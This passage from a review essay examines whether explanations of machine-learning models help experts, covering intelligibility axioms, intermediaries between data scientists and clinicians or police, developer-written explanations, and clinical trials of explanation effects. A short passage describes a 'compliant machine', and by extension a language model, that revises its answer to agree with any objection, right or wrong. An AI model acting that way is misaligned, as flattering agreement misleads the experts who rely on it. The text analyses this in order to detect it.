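Srinivasan and colleagues present their axioms only as sufficient conditions for intelligibility, so the axioms can't be used to show that a message was unintelligible. If extra knowledge doesn't improve a model, the model may already have contained it. If a doctor doesn't refute an explanation, she may have understood it and agreed.

The axioms may not even be sufficient for intelligibility. Srinivasan and colleagues anticipate the objection that the axioms are circular because a person must understand an explanation before she can refute it. They reply that this is why a refutation is evidence of understanding. But people also refute things they have misread. A doctor who takes "lactate +0.12" to mean that lactate has risen by 0.12 might reply, "That's wrong, it has been falling since noon." She has judged the explanation incorrect and given a reason,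 so the axiom implies that the chart was intelligible to her.

Baskar and colleagues give an even clearer case, though for a different purpose. A "lucky machine" makes the right prediction by chance and explains it with gibberish, which the person refutes. Under the refutation axiom, which they keep, the gibberish would count as intelligible.

Their definition of one-way intelligibility avoids this by no longer counting a refutation on its own. They explain that one can't tell from the tag REFUTE whether the sender understood the explanation and disagreed or couldn't follow it. The change reverses the result of the X-ray test. They count 17 ratifications, 11 refutations and two rejections, and only the 17 ratified explanations now qualify as intelligible to the radiologist. The explanation he corrected by pointing to the right upper lobe no longer qualifies.

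I think this is a step backwards. RATIFY has the same weakness as REFUTE, since a tired radiologist can approve an explanation without reading it. His written reason is much better evidence than either tag. Srinivasan and colleagues had suggested a stricter form of refutation that uses such reasons, in which the person must say whether the explanation is too general or too specific and give a counterexample. The doctor could reply that the alarm's reasoning is too general, because it would also flag a patient with no infection whose lactate rose after a seizure. Somebody can check whether the model would flag that patient. If it would, the doctor has probably understood the explanation. The misreading about falling lactate would fail the same test.

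A machine's REVISE tag is no more reliable. Baskar and colleagues describe a "compliant machine" that changes its hypothesis to suit the person, and they classify its sessions as two-way intelligible. A language model that gives in to any objection, right or wrong, would produce the same tags. One way to detect this would be to include some objections known to be false and check whether the model still revises its answer.

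Srinivasan and colleagues note that a person's performance may improve for reasons other than the explanation, and they ask for experiments designed to show that the explanation caused the improvement. In the later paper, Baskar and colleagues prove that one-way intelligibility under the protocol implies that one of the axioms applies. For REVISE, the proof assumes that an agent's performance improves whenever it revises its position to agree with the other agent. The assumption fails when a doctor adopts a machine's mistaken diagnosis.

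One partial answer is an "oracle", an infallible source for the correct prediction, such as the result of an experiment. If either agent already has the oracle's answer for a case and the session ends in agreement, both will have the right prediction. But on a ward that answer usually comes later, when the blood cultures are back, and it doesn't establish whether an explanation is correct.

The same caution applies to machines, though Srinivasan and colleagues don't extend it to them. If the sepsis model becomes more accurate after it gets the seizure input, it may have learned that seizures raise lactate. Or perhaps nurses record seizures more carefully for patients who already worry them, and the model has learned to use those records as a sign of the nurses' concern. The chemical relations raise a similar doubt, because they also gave the networks about 100 extra pieces of information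 on each molecule. Researchers could test this by assigning the relations to the wrong molecules and retraining. If the networks improved just as much, the chemistry could not have been the reason.

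## What happens when data scientists stand between the model and the expert?

The pathologist who corrected PEIRS worked with the system directly, but many experts have no direct contact with the model behind the advice they receive. A data scientist chooses the explanation method and what appears on the screen, and a colleague may then tell the experts how to interpret it. What a doctor learns about the model depends on how well these people understand both the model and her work. A better explanation method won't by itself close the gap between the people who build the model and the experts who receive its advice.

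For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people, mostly data scientists, at 20 companies about how they deal with model interpretability in their daily work. They distinguish "builders", who make a model, from "breakers", who know the field, the product or the law well enough to find the model's faults, and "consumers", who use its output. One person can play several roles.

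Some of the cooperation happened before a model existed. A data scientist in finance went through the available variables with business staff and asked which made sense for the product. In healthcare, a doctor told another data scientist there were five things doctors always looked at. A ranking of 200 features would have been useless to doctors, and so would a top ten they couldn't act on. Settling what the screen should show took several discussions.

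Two interviewees complained of a "curse of knowledge", meaning that builders find it hard to tell what other people don't know. Hong and colleagues conclude that interpretability in companies often consists of people in different roles comparing their ideas of the problem. But they heard this almost entirely from builders, whom they found through acquaintances and referrals, and the doctors may have seen those discussions differently.

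### Tax debt, sepsis and contractor safety

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied this cooperation in the three projects on which they based their six-gap scheme. Between 2019 and 2022 they held 15 interviews with 11 informants and examined documents, screenshots and demonstrations of the systems.

The first project began in 2018, when an Australian state's tax office hired a software company to predict who would fall behind on land tax. The model learned from about 200 million records on nearly 100,000 taxpayers, and call-centre staff were to use its predictions. The second was a real sepsis alert, also in Australia, which warns triage nurses about patients in an emergency waiting room. The third belonged to the safety team of a large American company that vets about 80,000 new contractors a year. A model assesses each contractor's written safety policies, and a reviewer decides whether to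 accept the assessment.

| Project | What people did | Gap it narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tax debt | A team leader took the data scientists through tax collection, from the first notice to legal action | Data scientists and the field |
| Tax debt | The builders taught tax staff what the model takes in and why a 90 per cent risk is not a certainty | Experts and the model |
| Tax debt | The data scientists combined a neural network with a more readable model | Data scientists and the model; the model and the field |
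| Sepsis | Data scientists and a clinical director showed nurses why strict cut-offs miss cases, such as a pulse of 120 counting as a sign of sepsis and 119 not | Experts and the field |
| Contractor safety | A data scientist showed an expert a passage the expert had misjudged | Experts and the field |
| Contractor safety | Reviewers rated, commented on and overrode the model's verdicts, and the data scientists retrained it on their feedback | The model and the field |

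In the early stages, people did most of the explaining, and two of the projects relied on a go-between. At the software company, a business architect asked tax staff questions such as whether three late payments meant a high risk, and passed the answers on to the data scientists. At the hospital, the clinical director explained clinical work to the data scientists but also let them talk to the clinicians directly. The director stayed available for questions but wanted the two groups to be able to manage alone.

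Under the official sepsis procedure, nurses are supposed to walk around the waiting area to look for changes in patients' conditions. The team designed the alert assuming that they did this, but the nurses were too busy. An explainer could not have revealed the mistake, because it was in the team's understanding of the ward, not in the model's calculation.

The system's explanations mattered more once staff had to decide individual cases. A call-centre worker can't ask a data scientist about every taxpayer, so the tax screen showed a colour from green to red, a percentage, a picture of the taxpayer's history with the office, and suggestions for what to do. The safety reviewers saw which standards a document met and the smallest set of words behind each verdict, and they could open the original document to check.

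In the tax office, both kinds of explanation contributed to the most useful discovery. People who had once been on interest-free payment plans tended to miss later payments for no apparent reason. The data scientists used the pictures of taxpayers' histories to show tax officers that many of these people believed their plan was still running. The data also showed that some taxpayers under 35 hadn't paid despite many letters, and the agency realised they might have moved without updating their addresses. It switched to email for that age group, and more of them paid on time, although Rinta-Kahila and colleagues don't report how many.

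The contractor project has the best example of one person explaining a model's verdict to another. The expert who had written the assessment criteria took a blind test against an early prototype and disputed one of its verdicts. A data scientist pointed to the relevant wording in the document. The expert could check it without relying on the data scientist's word, and admitted being wrong.

I am less convinced by the tax team's more readable model. The team added together the results of a neural network and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. One data scientist said the network was hard to explain, but they could show people which inputs mattered most in the forest. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues count this as a gain in explainability. But those inputs explain only the forest's results. If the neural network puts a taxpayer over the threshold, the tax officer may see reasons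 that had little to do with it. The builders would then have created a model-to-explainer gap while trying to make the model easier to explain.

The evidence that these gaps narrowed also comes mostly from people who built or managed the systems. The informants included a tax team leader and the clinical director but no triage nurse or call-centre worker, and nobody tested what the users understood. The sepsis system had only completed a pilot. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues warn that some of the methods may work less well in the long run, and that their findings mainly apply to organisations with a say in how their system is built. A hospital that buys a finished product may have nobody to report problems to, such as the one with the waiting room.

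Developers who work with experts may alternate between excluding and including their knowledge, as Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2021) observed during the development of a hiring system in *When the Machine Meets the Expert*. Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, argues from a study of scientists and software developers that training and continuing contact with developers should come first, as a foundation for any explanation features.

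### What developers write without that contact

*Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on what happens when developers have to explain a model to people they have never met. The participants were 194 students on a graduate course in software engineering and machine learning, nearly two-thirds of whom had done data science in a job, an internship or research. The students had also had lectures and a lab session on explanation methods, with a brief warning that different people need different explanations.

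Each student spent about eight hours on a hypothetical low-cost device that nurses or volunteers would use to screen people for diabetic eye disease. The students received a trained image model and had to write two kinds of explanation, one for the device as a whole, as in a handbook, and one for a single patient's result.

In the first experiment, 124 students each received one of six versions of a policy on explanations. The policy was either a single sentence or that sentence plus a detailed list of requirements. Some versions said the purpose was to help people work with AI, some said it was to preserve people's dignity, and the rest gave no purpose. The students assessed their own compliance, and their grades didn't depend on it. In the second experiment, 70 students from the next semester all received the detailed list, and their grades depended on following it. They also learned that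 the handbook was for nurses or volunteers and the individual explanation was for patients.

The researchers judged 88 per cent of the solutions likely to be unintelligible to anyone without machine learning expertise. In the first experiment, 98 per cent of the explanations of individual results marked regions or pixels on the eye image, often with no instructions for reading the marks. More than half of the general explanations included technical measures of accuracy that mean little to a nurse. One student printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Another produced a chart that attributed the diagnosis to inputs with names like "image_embedding_973".

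Changing the policy's wording or purpose made almost no difference. Grading raised compliance with nearly every requirement, but even then only 20 per cent of students reported which personal data the device had used, and 47 per cent explained how to report misuse or harm. The explanations remained about as hard to understand, though more of them covered how people would use the device and what could go wrong.

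The students complained mainly about having to write in plain language. They rarely mentioned not knowing what a nurse or patient would want to know, and in the first experiment they often claimed to have met requirements they plainly hadn't. Nahar and colleagues think the explanations were bad mainly because the students didn't take the user's point of view. The policy described the result developers should achieve but no method for achieving it, such as interviewing a nurse.

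A few students did much better. One told the patient, "Your eye scan shows proliferative diabetic retinopathy, a serious condition", then described the danger to the patient's sight and advised seeing a specialist urgently. The clinicians the researchers had consulted preferred even less detail. They would have left out the marked image and told the patient only the result, what to do next and whom to contact with questions.

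No nurses or patients rated the explanations, so the 88 per cent is the researchers' judgement of what such people would understand, though two raters agreed closely when they scored the same sample. By a standard reading-level formula, only four of the individual explanations were simple enough for an eighth-grade pupil, but the formula penalises long words such as "retinopathy", which is the name of the disease. The comparison between graded and ungraded students is weaker than the comparison of policy versions, because the researchers assigned students at random only within the first experiment.

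Professional developers would probably know more about healthcare than these students and might have a clinician to ask, so the experiment is less informative about hospitals that already have someone like the clinical director. It is still good evidence against leaving the job to developers who have only a policy and an explanation library. Nahar and colleagues suggest having developers interview users, test drafts on them and revise, which would create the missing contact. They haven't yet tested whether this works.

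People who use explanation methods in their own projects report similar trouble. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 of the 34 respondents (44.1 per cent) found it challenging to understand the results or explain them to end users, and 13 (38.2 per cent) had difficulty fitting the methods into their existing workflow or system. Moshkovitz and colleagues elsewhere say that the first group "struggled to communicate outputs to decision-makers" and that the second could not integrate explanations into workflows. Both descriptions are stronger than the questionnaire's wording, and some of the 15 may themselves have had trouble understanding the results.

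Of the 34 respondents, 24 worked in academia and only six in industry, so the percentages are a poor guide to how common these problems are in hospitals or banks. Half said their explanations were meant for experts outside machine learning, but only four had run a user study to check whether the explanations were correct. The survey also reached nine people who had used only models that are readable by design, and three of them reported the same difficulty with end users. Nine people are too few for a comparison, but readable models evidently still have to be explained.

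### How police go-betweens replaced the algorithm

An organisation can also assign the explaining to someone who is neither a data scientist nor the final user. The Dutch police did this with a system that predicts where and when crimes such as burglary are likely to happen. Each week the system produced a map with darker squares for higher risk, and intelligence officers had to turn it into advice for the police managers who decide where to send patrols. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg et al., 2022) follows this work over 31 months, during which the intelligence officers' role changed twice.

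At first the intelligence officers were messengers who passed the predictions to managers largely unchanged. The managers could do little with a list of squares, so the officers became interpreters and tried to learn both how the system reached its predictions and what the managers needed. They came to understand the managers' needs well but learned very little about the system. Eventually they became what Waardenburg and colleagues call curators, and substituted their own judgement for the algorithm's predictions.

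The advice probably became more useful as the intelligence officers learned more about police work. It also lost its connection to the model, and the people who received it didn't necessarily notice. *Hotspots and Blind Spots*, a paper about the same fieldwork, reports that police officers came to believe more strongly in the objectivity of algorithmic decisions, even though the recommendations they received were largely subjective. The paper calls this a paradox, but the police officers may have simply credited the algorithm for better advice because they thought the advice came from it.

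Waardenburg and colleagues explain the change by the opacity of machine learning, which left the intelligence officers facing a boundary they could not cross. I doubt this is the whole explanation. The system used logistic regression, a weighted sum like the hypothetical antibiotics model, which its builder could read easily. It had 47 predictive inputs, and weekly retraining made it hard even for the data scientists to follow in practice. But the data scientists could have listed the inputs that contributed most to a particular square. They worked in a different building from the intelligence officers and met them about twice a year. One manager could not follow an intelligence officer's technical explanation.

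More contact might not have been enough. A manager who learned that a square was dark because of its average house price and the time since the last burglary would still have had to work out what a patrol should do there. The intelligence officers were well placed to help with this vocabulary gap, but they would have done so more safely if they had known what the model was doing.

### What go-betweens add and what they can hide

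The clinical director and the intelligence officers were both go-betweens, but the director encouraged clinicians and data scientists to talk directly. Clinicians therefore had some chance of finding out if the director misunderstood something about the sepsis model. A police manager who relied entirely on an intelligence officer had much less chance of noticing the officer's mistakes. A go-between is also less risky when the expert can inspect the evidence, as the contractor reviewers could by opening the original document.

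Suppose the invented ward has a liaison nurse who reads the alerts and tells the doctor about the important ones. She knows about the old blood sample and the seizure and can tell the data scientists about both. The doctor can ask her what she means and get an answer that fits the situation. None of the explanation methods described so far would do all of this without help.

But the nurse might also tell the doctor, "The model thinks this patient has sepsis." The model's risk estimate was 0.34, so if its estimates are accurate, about two in three patients with that score don't have sepsis. Whether the nurse left this out to save time or never knew it, the doctor hears a confident statement.

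Go-betweens may also have reasons to make a model sound better than it is. Many of the people Hong and colleagues interviewed wanted interpretability partly to persuade coworkers that their models could be trusted. A few thought that including an explanation reassured people even if it didn't explain any particular decision. One worried that coworkers would trust AI because everyone around them did, and then build "assumptions on top of assumptions".

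A simplified explanation can be honest, as long as the model is simple too. The team behind the real sepsis alert planned to introduce unfamiliar variables and interactions slowly, so that clinicians wouldn't be overwhelmed and stop paying attention. Clinicians' understanding can grow with the model if it starts with a few familiar inputs and adds more over time. But if the model uses every input from the first day and only the explanation is simple, they will be wrong about the model until somebody tells them the rest.

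A doctor who disagrees with the liaison nurse's advice can't tell whether the disagreement is with the model or the nurse. Software can check a language model's rewording against the original numbers, but spoken advice usually leaves nothing to check. If the nurse quietly ignores alarms she thinks are silly, the data scientists don't hear the objections that could have helped them correct the model.

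The ward could reduce these risks by showing the doctor the model's output beside the nurse's advice and recording when and why the nurse departs from it. It could later check whether the nurse or the model was right more often. If the nurse was, the doctors should know that they are relying on her and not on the model. This check would have been harder for the Dutch police, because a patrol may prevent the burglary that an intelligence officer expected, which would make a good recommendation look like a mistake in the records.

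## Do explanations help experts make better decisions?

Data scientists and go-betweens explain models mostly to help people make better decisions with them. Studies of whether this works measure at least five outcomes and often treat one as a substitute for another.

| Outcome | On the invented sepsis ward |
|---|---|
| Feeling that one understands | The doctor says the chart makes sense |
| Predicting the model | She can tell whether the alarm would have sounded at a lactate of 2.2 |
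| Relying on the model when it is right | She treats a patient who does have sepsis after the alarm sounds |
| Rejecting the model when it is wrong | She overrules an alarm that a seizure set off |
| Deciding better together than either alone | She makes fewer mistakes with the alarm than without it, and fewer than the alarm would make by itself |

People can feel that they understand an explanation they have misread. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, 200 online participants judged statements about four kinds of explanation, all faithful to simple models. Some statements were about what the explanation showed, and others were about what it left open. Participants understood feature importance better than counterfactuals, but they also drew more unsupported conclusions from it. Those who drew such conclusions were more confident than those who noticed the limits. On the ward, a doctor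 who learns that the alarm would have stayed off at a lactate of 2.2 might conclude that lactate is the model's most important input, although a counterfactual doesn't show which input matters most.

Overall accuracy can also hide a change in how people use a model. Let $a$ be the share of cases the model gets right, $r$ the share of those that the doctor also gets right, and $s$ the share of the model's mistakes that she avoids. Her accuracy is then

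$$\text{accuracy} = a\,r + (1-a)\,s$$

Suppose the model is right 80 per cent of the time, $r$ is 0.90 and $s$ is 0.50. Her accuracy is 0.72 + 0.10, or 82 per cent. A persuasive explanation that raises $r$ to 0.95 and lowers $s$ to 0.30 leaves her accuracy at 0.76 + 0.06, still 82 per cent. But if the same model is right only 60 per cent of the time at another hospital, she gets 74 per cent of cases right without the explanation and 69 per cent with it.

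### Trials with doctors

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. The study gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. For each case, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They saw two cases without a model, three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions from a model built to be systematically biased. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations with the predictions.

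Without a model, the clinicians were 73.0 per cent accurate. The table gives the change from that level in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Systematically biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, explanations recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Explanations may therefore help somewhat or do slight harm, but the trial makes it very unlikely that they undo all of the damage.

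These estimates also indicate how often a model could be biased before clinicians would do better without it. The gains and losses cancel out when the model is biased in about one case in five if clinicians see only its predictions, and in about one in three if they also see explanations. This favours explanations, although the wide intervals make both figures rough.

In the most favourable recent trial, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each reviewed 20 real cases, with scans and a short history, and typed in a diagnosis for each. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

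Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the bare diagnosis (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 14.2). Part of that 7.2-point advantage probably comes from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its own accuracy from 75 to 80 per cent, or one more correct case out of 20. The advantage persisted when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the advice was right, but it was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases in which all three forms of advice were equally right or equally wrong. On those cases the radiologists were 94.0 per cent accurate with the reasoning, 95.8 per cent with the list and 89.6 per cent with the bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues object that this comparison leaves out the cases where the advice made the most difference.

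The paper concludes that seeing the model's reasoning helps doctors detect its mistakes, but its figures for how often radiologists followed the advice don't support this very well.

| GPT-4's advice | Bare diagnosis | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
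| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often when the model gave its reasoning as when it gave only an answer. Reasoning did much better than a ranked list of diagnoses, but so did the answer alone. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning was wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis 94.0 per cent of the time, which we would not expect if they were checking each step. The model made only a few mistakes in each format, and not always on the same cases, so these percentages are uncertain.

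The third trial, reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025), compared 153 primary care physicians with 623 lay people as they diagnosed skin conditions from images with the help of a model and several kinds of explanation. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. According to *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026), explanations written by a language model raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4 per cent when the model was right, more than the other forms of help did. When the model was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 per cent with the written explanation and by 14.6 per cent with the prediction alone.

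The physicians improved by 17.7 per cent with written explanations and by 25.8 per cent with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, their confidence matched their accuracy better when they had the explanations. Comparing accuracy alone would miss this benefit, which matters because a doctor who knows she is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

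Accounts of the study differ on how well training protects people from wrong advice. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that clinicians were not misled by it, whereas Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the persuasive effect fades sharply with clinical training, "though not completely". The second account fits better with the hospital trial, in which trained clinicians lost 11 points with a biased model. Expertise probably protects people best on cases they could have diagnosed without help.

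### What the reviews add up to

How well explanations seem to work depends heavily on what they are compared with. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled studies from 27 articles in which people chose among fixed options. People with a model and its explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better (95 per cent interval 0.01 to 0.16) than people with the same kind of model and no explanation. If scores follow a bell curve, the 0.09 gain would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

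Even that estimate may be too high. The effect was 0.05 and not significant in studies with a low risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with a high risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

The same distinction accounts for much of the disagreement between two 2026 reviews of medical studies. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports better diagnosis in 23 of 34 studies, but most of them compared clinicians before and after they received AI help, so the improvement may come from the model's predictions rather than the explanations. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* includes 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no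 difference in six and worsened it in two.

This count gives small and large studies equal weight, though the small ones can seldom detect an effect of the size Haag found. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, for example, eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients unaided, with a recommended dose, and with both a recommended dose and an explanation. Accuracy improved slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and one that small was very unlikely to be with only eight clinicians.

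People working with a model also tend to do worse than the better of the two alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 74 studies, found this pattern and found that explanations didn't change it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same studies and found that participants usually weren't told which of their decisions were correct. A typical participant did about 30 cases in one sitting, with no practice.

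Berger and colleagues compared the performance of people working with a model to that of the better of the two alone. With explanations but no feedback, people working with a model did 0.31 standard deviations worse (interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48 and only 24 of the 370 results came from such conditions. None of the studies assigned people to get feedback or not, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. It is still a sensible hypothesis that feedback makes explanations more useful, because a doctor who never finds out which alarms were false has little chance of learning which explanations go with false alarms.

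The weak average results are limited evidence about hospitals, where people use the same system for years. But feedback in hospitals is often poor. If a doctor gives antibiotics after a sepsis alarm and the patient recovers, the doctor may never know whether the patient had sepsis.

On this evidence, adding an explanation to a model's advice improves experts' decisions only slightly on average, at best, and does not reliably stop them from following wrong advice.

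### Persuasion, effort and overload

The results are weak partly because explanations can persuade people of wrong answers as well as right ones. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this the "white box paradox". MIT IMES reports that lay participants in the dermatology study found vague or generic explanations more convincing. A vague explanation contains little that a reader could recognise as false.

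iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment with evaluators who screened real entries to a social-impact competition run through MIT Solve. AI recommendations without explanations improved their decisions. Adding a written rationale made the evaluators follow the advice more often and challenge wrong advice less, without making their decisions any better.

Trust is therefore a poor measure of success. In the review of medical imaging, 24 of 33 assessments found that explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence, but that is an improvement only where clinicians had trusted the model too little. Martens and colleagues describe a doctor who follows flawed advice because nothing in the explanation conflicts with what she already believes, and her agreement would count as a success on a trust questionnaire.

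Checking also takes effort. GPT-4's step-by-step answers in the radiology trial averaged 189 words, three times as long as its answers without the steps. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people decide whether to check advice by weighing the effort against the benefit. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. How often they accepted wrong advice depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money they could earn by being right. By this account, a doctor who accepts an alarm without reading the chart may have judged, perhaps correctly, that other patients need the time more.

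An explanation can also be correct and still exceed what a person can apply. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2021), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues had people study rules that a program had learned for a simple two-player game. The researchers predicted that the rules would help only if they fell within a "cognitive window", an idea descended from Michie's "human window". It limits both the number of possible rules a learner has to consider and the mental work needed to apply them. Compared with people who learned the game by themselves, those who studied rules within these limits played significantly better, and those who studied rules that exceeded them played significantly worse. The players were learning a game from scratch, however, so the harm may not extend to experts such as experienced doctors, who can ignore a rule they find unwieldy.

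Explanations may also draw attention to the wrong facts. Haag cites an investment experiment by Bauer and colleagues in which explanations changed how people weighed the available information and sometimes made their decisions worse. On the ward, a chart that puts lactate at the top may lead the doctor to focus on lactate when she should be looking at the patient's skin and asking about her breathing.

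### Explanations an expert can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that most explanations fail to make a person and a model together outperform either alone because they don't help the person verify the model's answer. In a maze, the best explanation is the suggested route itself, because anyone can trace it to see whether it hits a wall, which is much quicker than finding a way out. A list of feature attributions doesn't allow this kind of check. A doctor can confirm that lactate added 0.12 to the risk score and be no closer to knowing whether the patient has sepsis.

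The reviewers in the contractor-safety project had something more like the maze route, since they could open the document and read the passage behind a verdict. A sepsis display could do part of this by linking each value to the laboratory record, where the doctor would see at once that the blood sample was five hours old. The doctor still could not verify the prediction, because nobody can look up whether a patient is about to deteriorate. For forecasts, then, the principle mostly helps with checking the inputs.

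*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes "evaluative AI", in which the expert chooses a hypothesis and the system returns the evidence for and against it. The system need not give a recommendation for the expert to accept or reject. Doctors already work in a similar way, usually with two or three possible diagnoses in mind.

One way to compute such evidence is the weight of evidence, which compares how likely a finding $e$ is if a hypothesis $h$ is true with how likely it is otherwise:

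$$\text{woe}(h : e) = \log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

Suppose 60 per cent of the invented ward's patients with sepsis have a lactate above 2, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. The ratio is 4, and its natural logarithm, the weight, is 1.39, so a high lactate clearly favours sepsis. Now suppose that among patients who have just had a seizure, 60 per cent have a high lactate whether or not they have sepsis. The ratio is then 1 and the weight is 0. A doctor who entered the seizure would see the main evidence for sepsis disappear, which answers her question much more directly than "lactate +0.12".

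Le, Miller and colleagues tested this method in *Towards the New XAI* (2024), with people judging house prices. Participants who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis were more accurate than those who got either a recommendation or an explanation without one. They also relied less on the model, and slightly more often failed to rely on it when they should have. Judging house prices is less demanding than clinical work, and a tired doctor may want a recommendation.

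In the radiology trial, doctors accepted wrong advice most often when it came as a ranked list. The list resembled Miller's proposal, but GPT-4 chose all five diagnoses and put one at the top. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options can seem complete, so doctors stop looking for a diagnosis that isn't on it. Miller's design avoids this only if doctors can add their own hypotheses, such as "recent seizure".

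Another option is to hide the model's answer until the expert has given hers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) argues for combining independent human and AI judgements, because people given advice often ignore it when it is accurate and rely on it too much when it isn't, and may lose skill over time. Suppose each case has two possible answers, and a doctor is right in 73 per cent of cases and a model in 75 per cent. If they agree, their answer is used, and if they disagree, a second doctor who is also right 73 per cent of the time decides. If all three make their mistakes independently, the final decision is right in about 83 per cent of cases.

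This approach requires no explanation. But the ward would need the second doctor for more than a third of its patients, and the gain would be smaller in practice because many of the same cases are hard for both people and models. The approach also conflicts with research, cited by Spitzer and colleagues, in which suggestions improved diagnosis most when doctors saw them before forming an initial impression.

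### Could validation replace explanation?

If explanations add so little, perhaps hospitals should ask for evidence that a model works instead. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that medicine has long accepted treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilizes mood. He argues that because medical theories have often been wrong, careful evidence that something works is a better guide than a plausible account of why. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) similarly argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that thorough validation would protect patients better than current explanation methods, which can help developers examine a model but can't justify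 a decision about an individual patient.

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) argues on philosophical grounds that the decision needs an explanation, not the machine. Someone refused a loan deserves reasons because of what the refusal does to her, whether a person or a machine made the decision. But Robbins adds that an explanation helps only if we already know which considerations are acceptable, in which case we could program them directly and wouldn't need machine learning.

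People can often recognise an unacceptable reason without being able to list all the acceptable ones and their weights. For example, one model for pneumonia patients had learned to treat asthma as protective. Doctors knew that asthma was a bad reason to send a patient home, even though they couldn't have written down a complete formula for the risk of death.

A later paper, *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025), separates outputs that somebody can verify from those that nobody can. A biopsy shows whether a mole was cancerous, and a game of chess shows whether a move was good. Explaining such outputs may teach researchers something, but the ethical value is doubtful, since we can test the model directly. No test shows whether a job applicant was the best candidate. For decisions like this, Robbins argues that people should debate the criteria themselves, and that an explanation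 method only adds a second opaque process to the first. Robbins compares this to judging a translation from German without knowing any German.

The comparison goes too far, because developers can test the translation, for instance by raising a patient's temperature in the data and running the model again. Verification also comes too late for many decisions. For example, a doctor may have to decide about antibiotics before blood cultures show whether the patient has an infection.

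Validation can also fall short. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alkan, Sivangi et al., 2025) distinguishes internal validation, on patients like those in the training data, from external validation, on patients from other places or times. A model that predicts whether symptoms will persist after a first episode of psychosis performed about as well at other sites (AUROC 0.73) as it did internally (0.74), but the pneumonia network fell from 0.93 to 0.82 at a third hospital. Few studies do both kinds of validation, according to the paper, and a model's risk estimates can become unreliable when patients or treatments change. A hospital that relies on validation instead of explanations may therefore lack adequate validation too.

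The analogy with drugs is also incomplete, because a model affects patients only through what doctors do with its advice, while aspirin works whether or not the doctor understands it. A trial of the model alone doesn't measure how doctors use the advice. The equivalent of a drug trial would compare patients whose doctors have the model with patients whose doctors don't. In a third group, the doctors could have the model with explanations.

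Even a well-tested drug comes with a list of patients who shouldn't take it. The doctor with the seizure patient similarly needs to know that the sepsis model doesn't account for seizures, and the instructions could include that warning without explaining any individual alarm. This is probably the best compromise between the two positions for everyday use, and it leaves explanation methods to the developers who look for faults like the asthma rule. Martens and colleagues list other purposes of explanations that accuracy trials don't measure, such as justifying a decision to a customer and helping people learn about their own field.

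### What the law asks for

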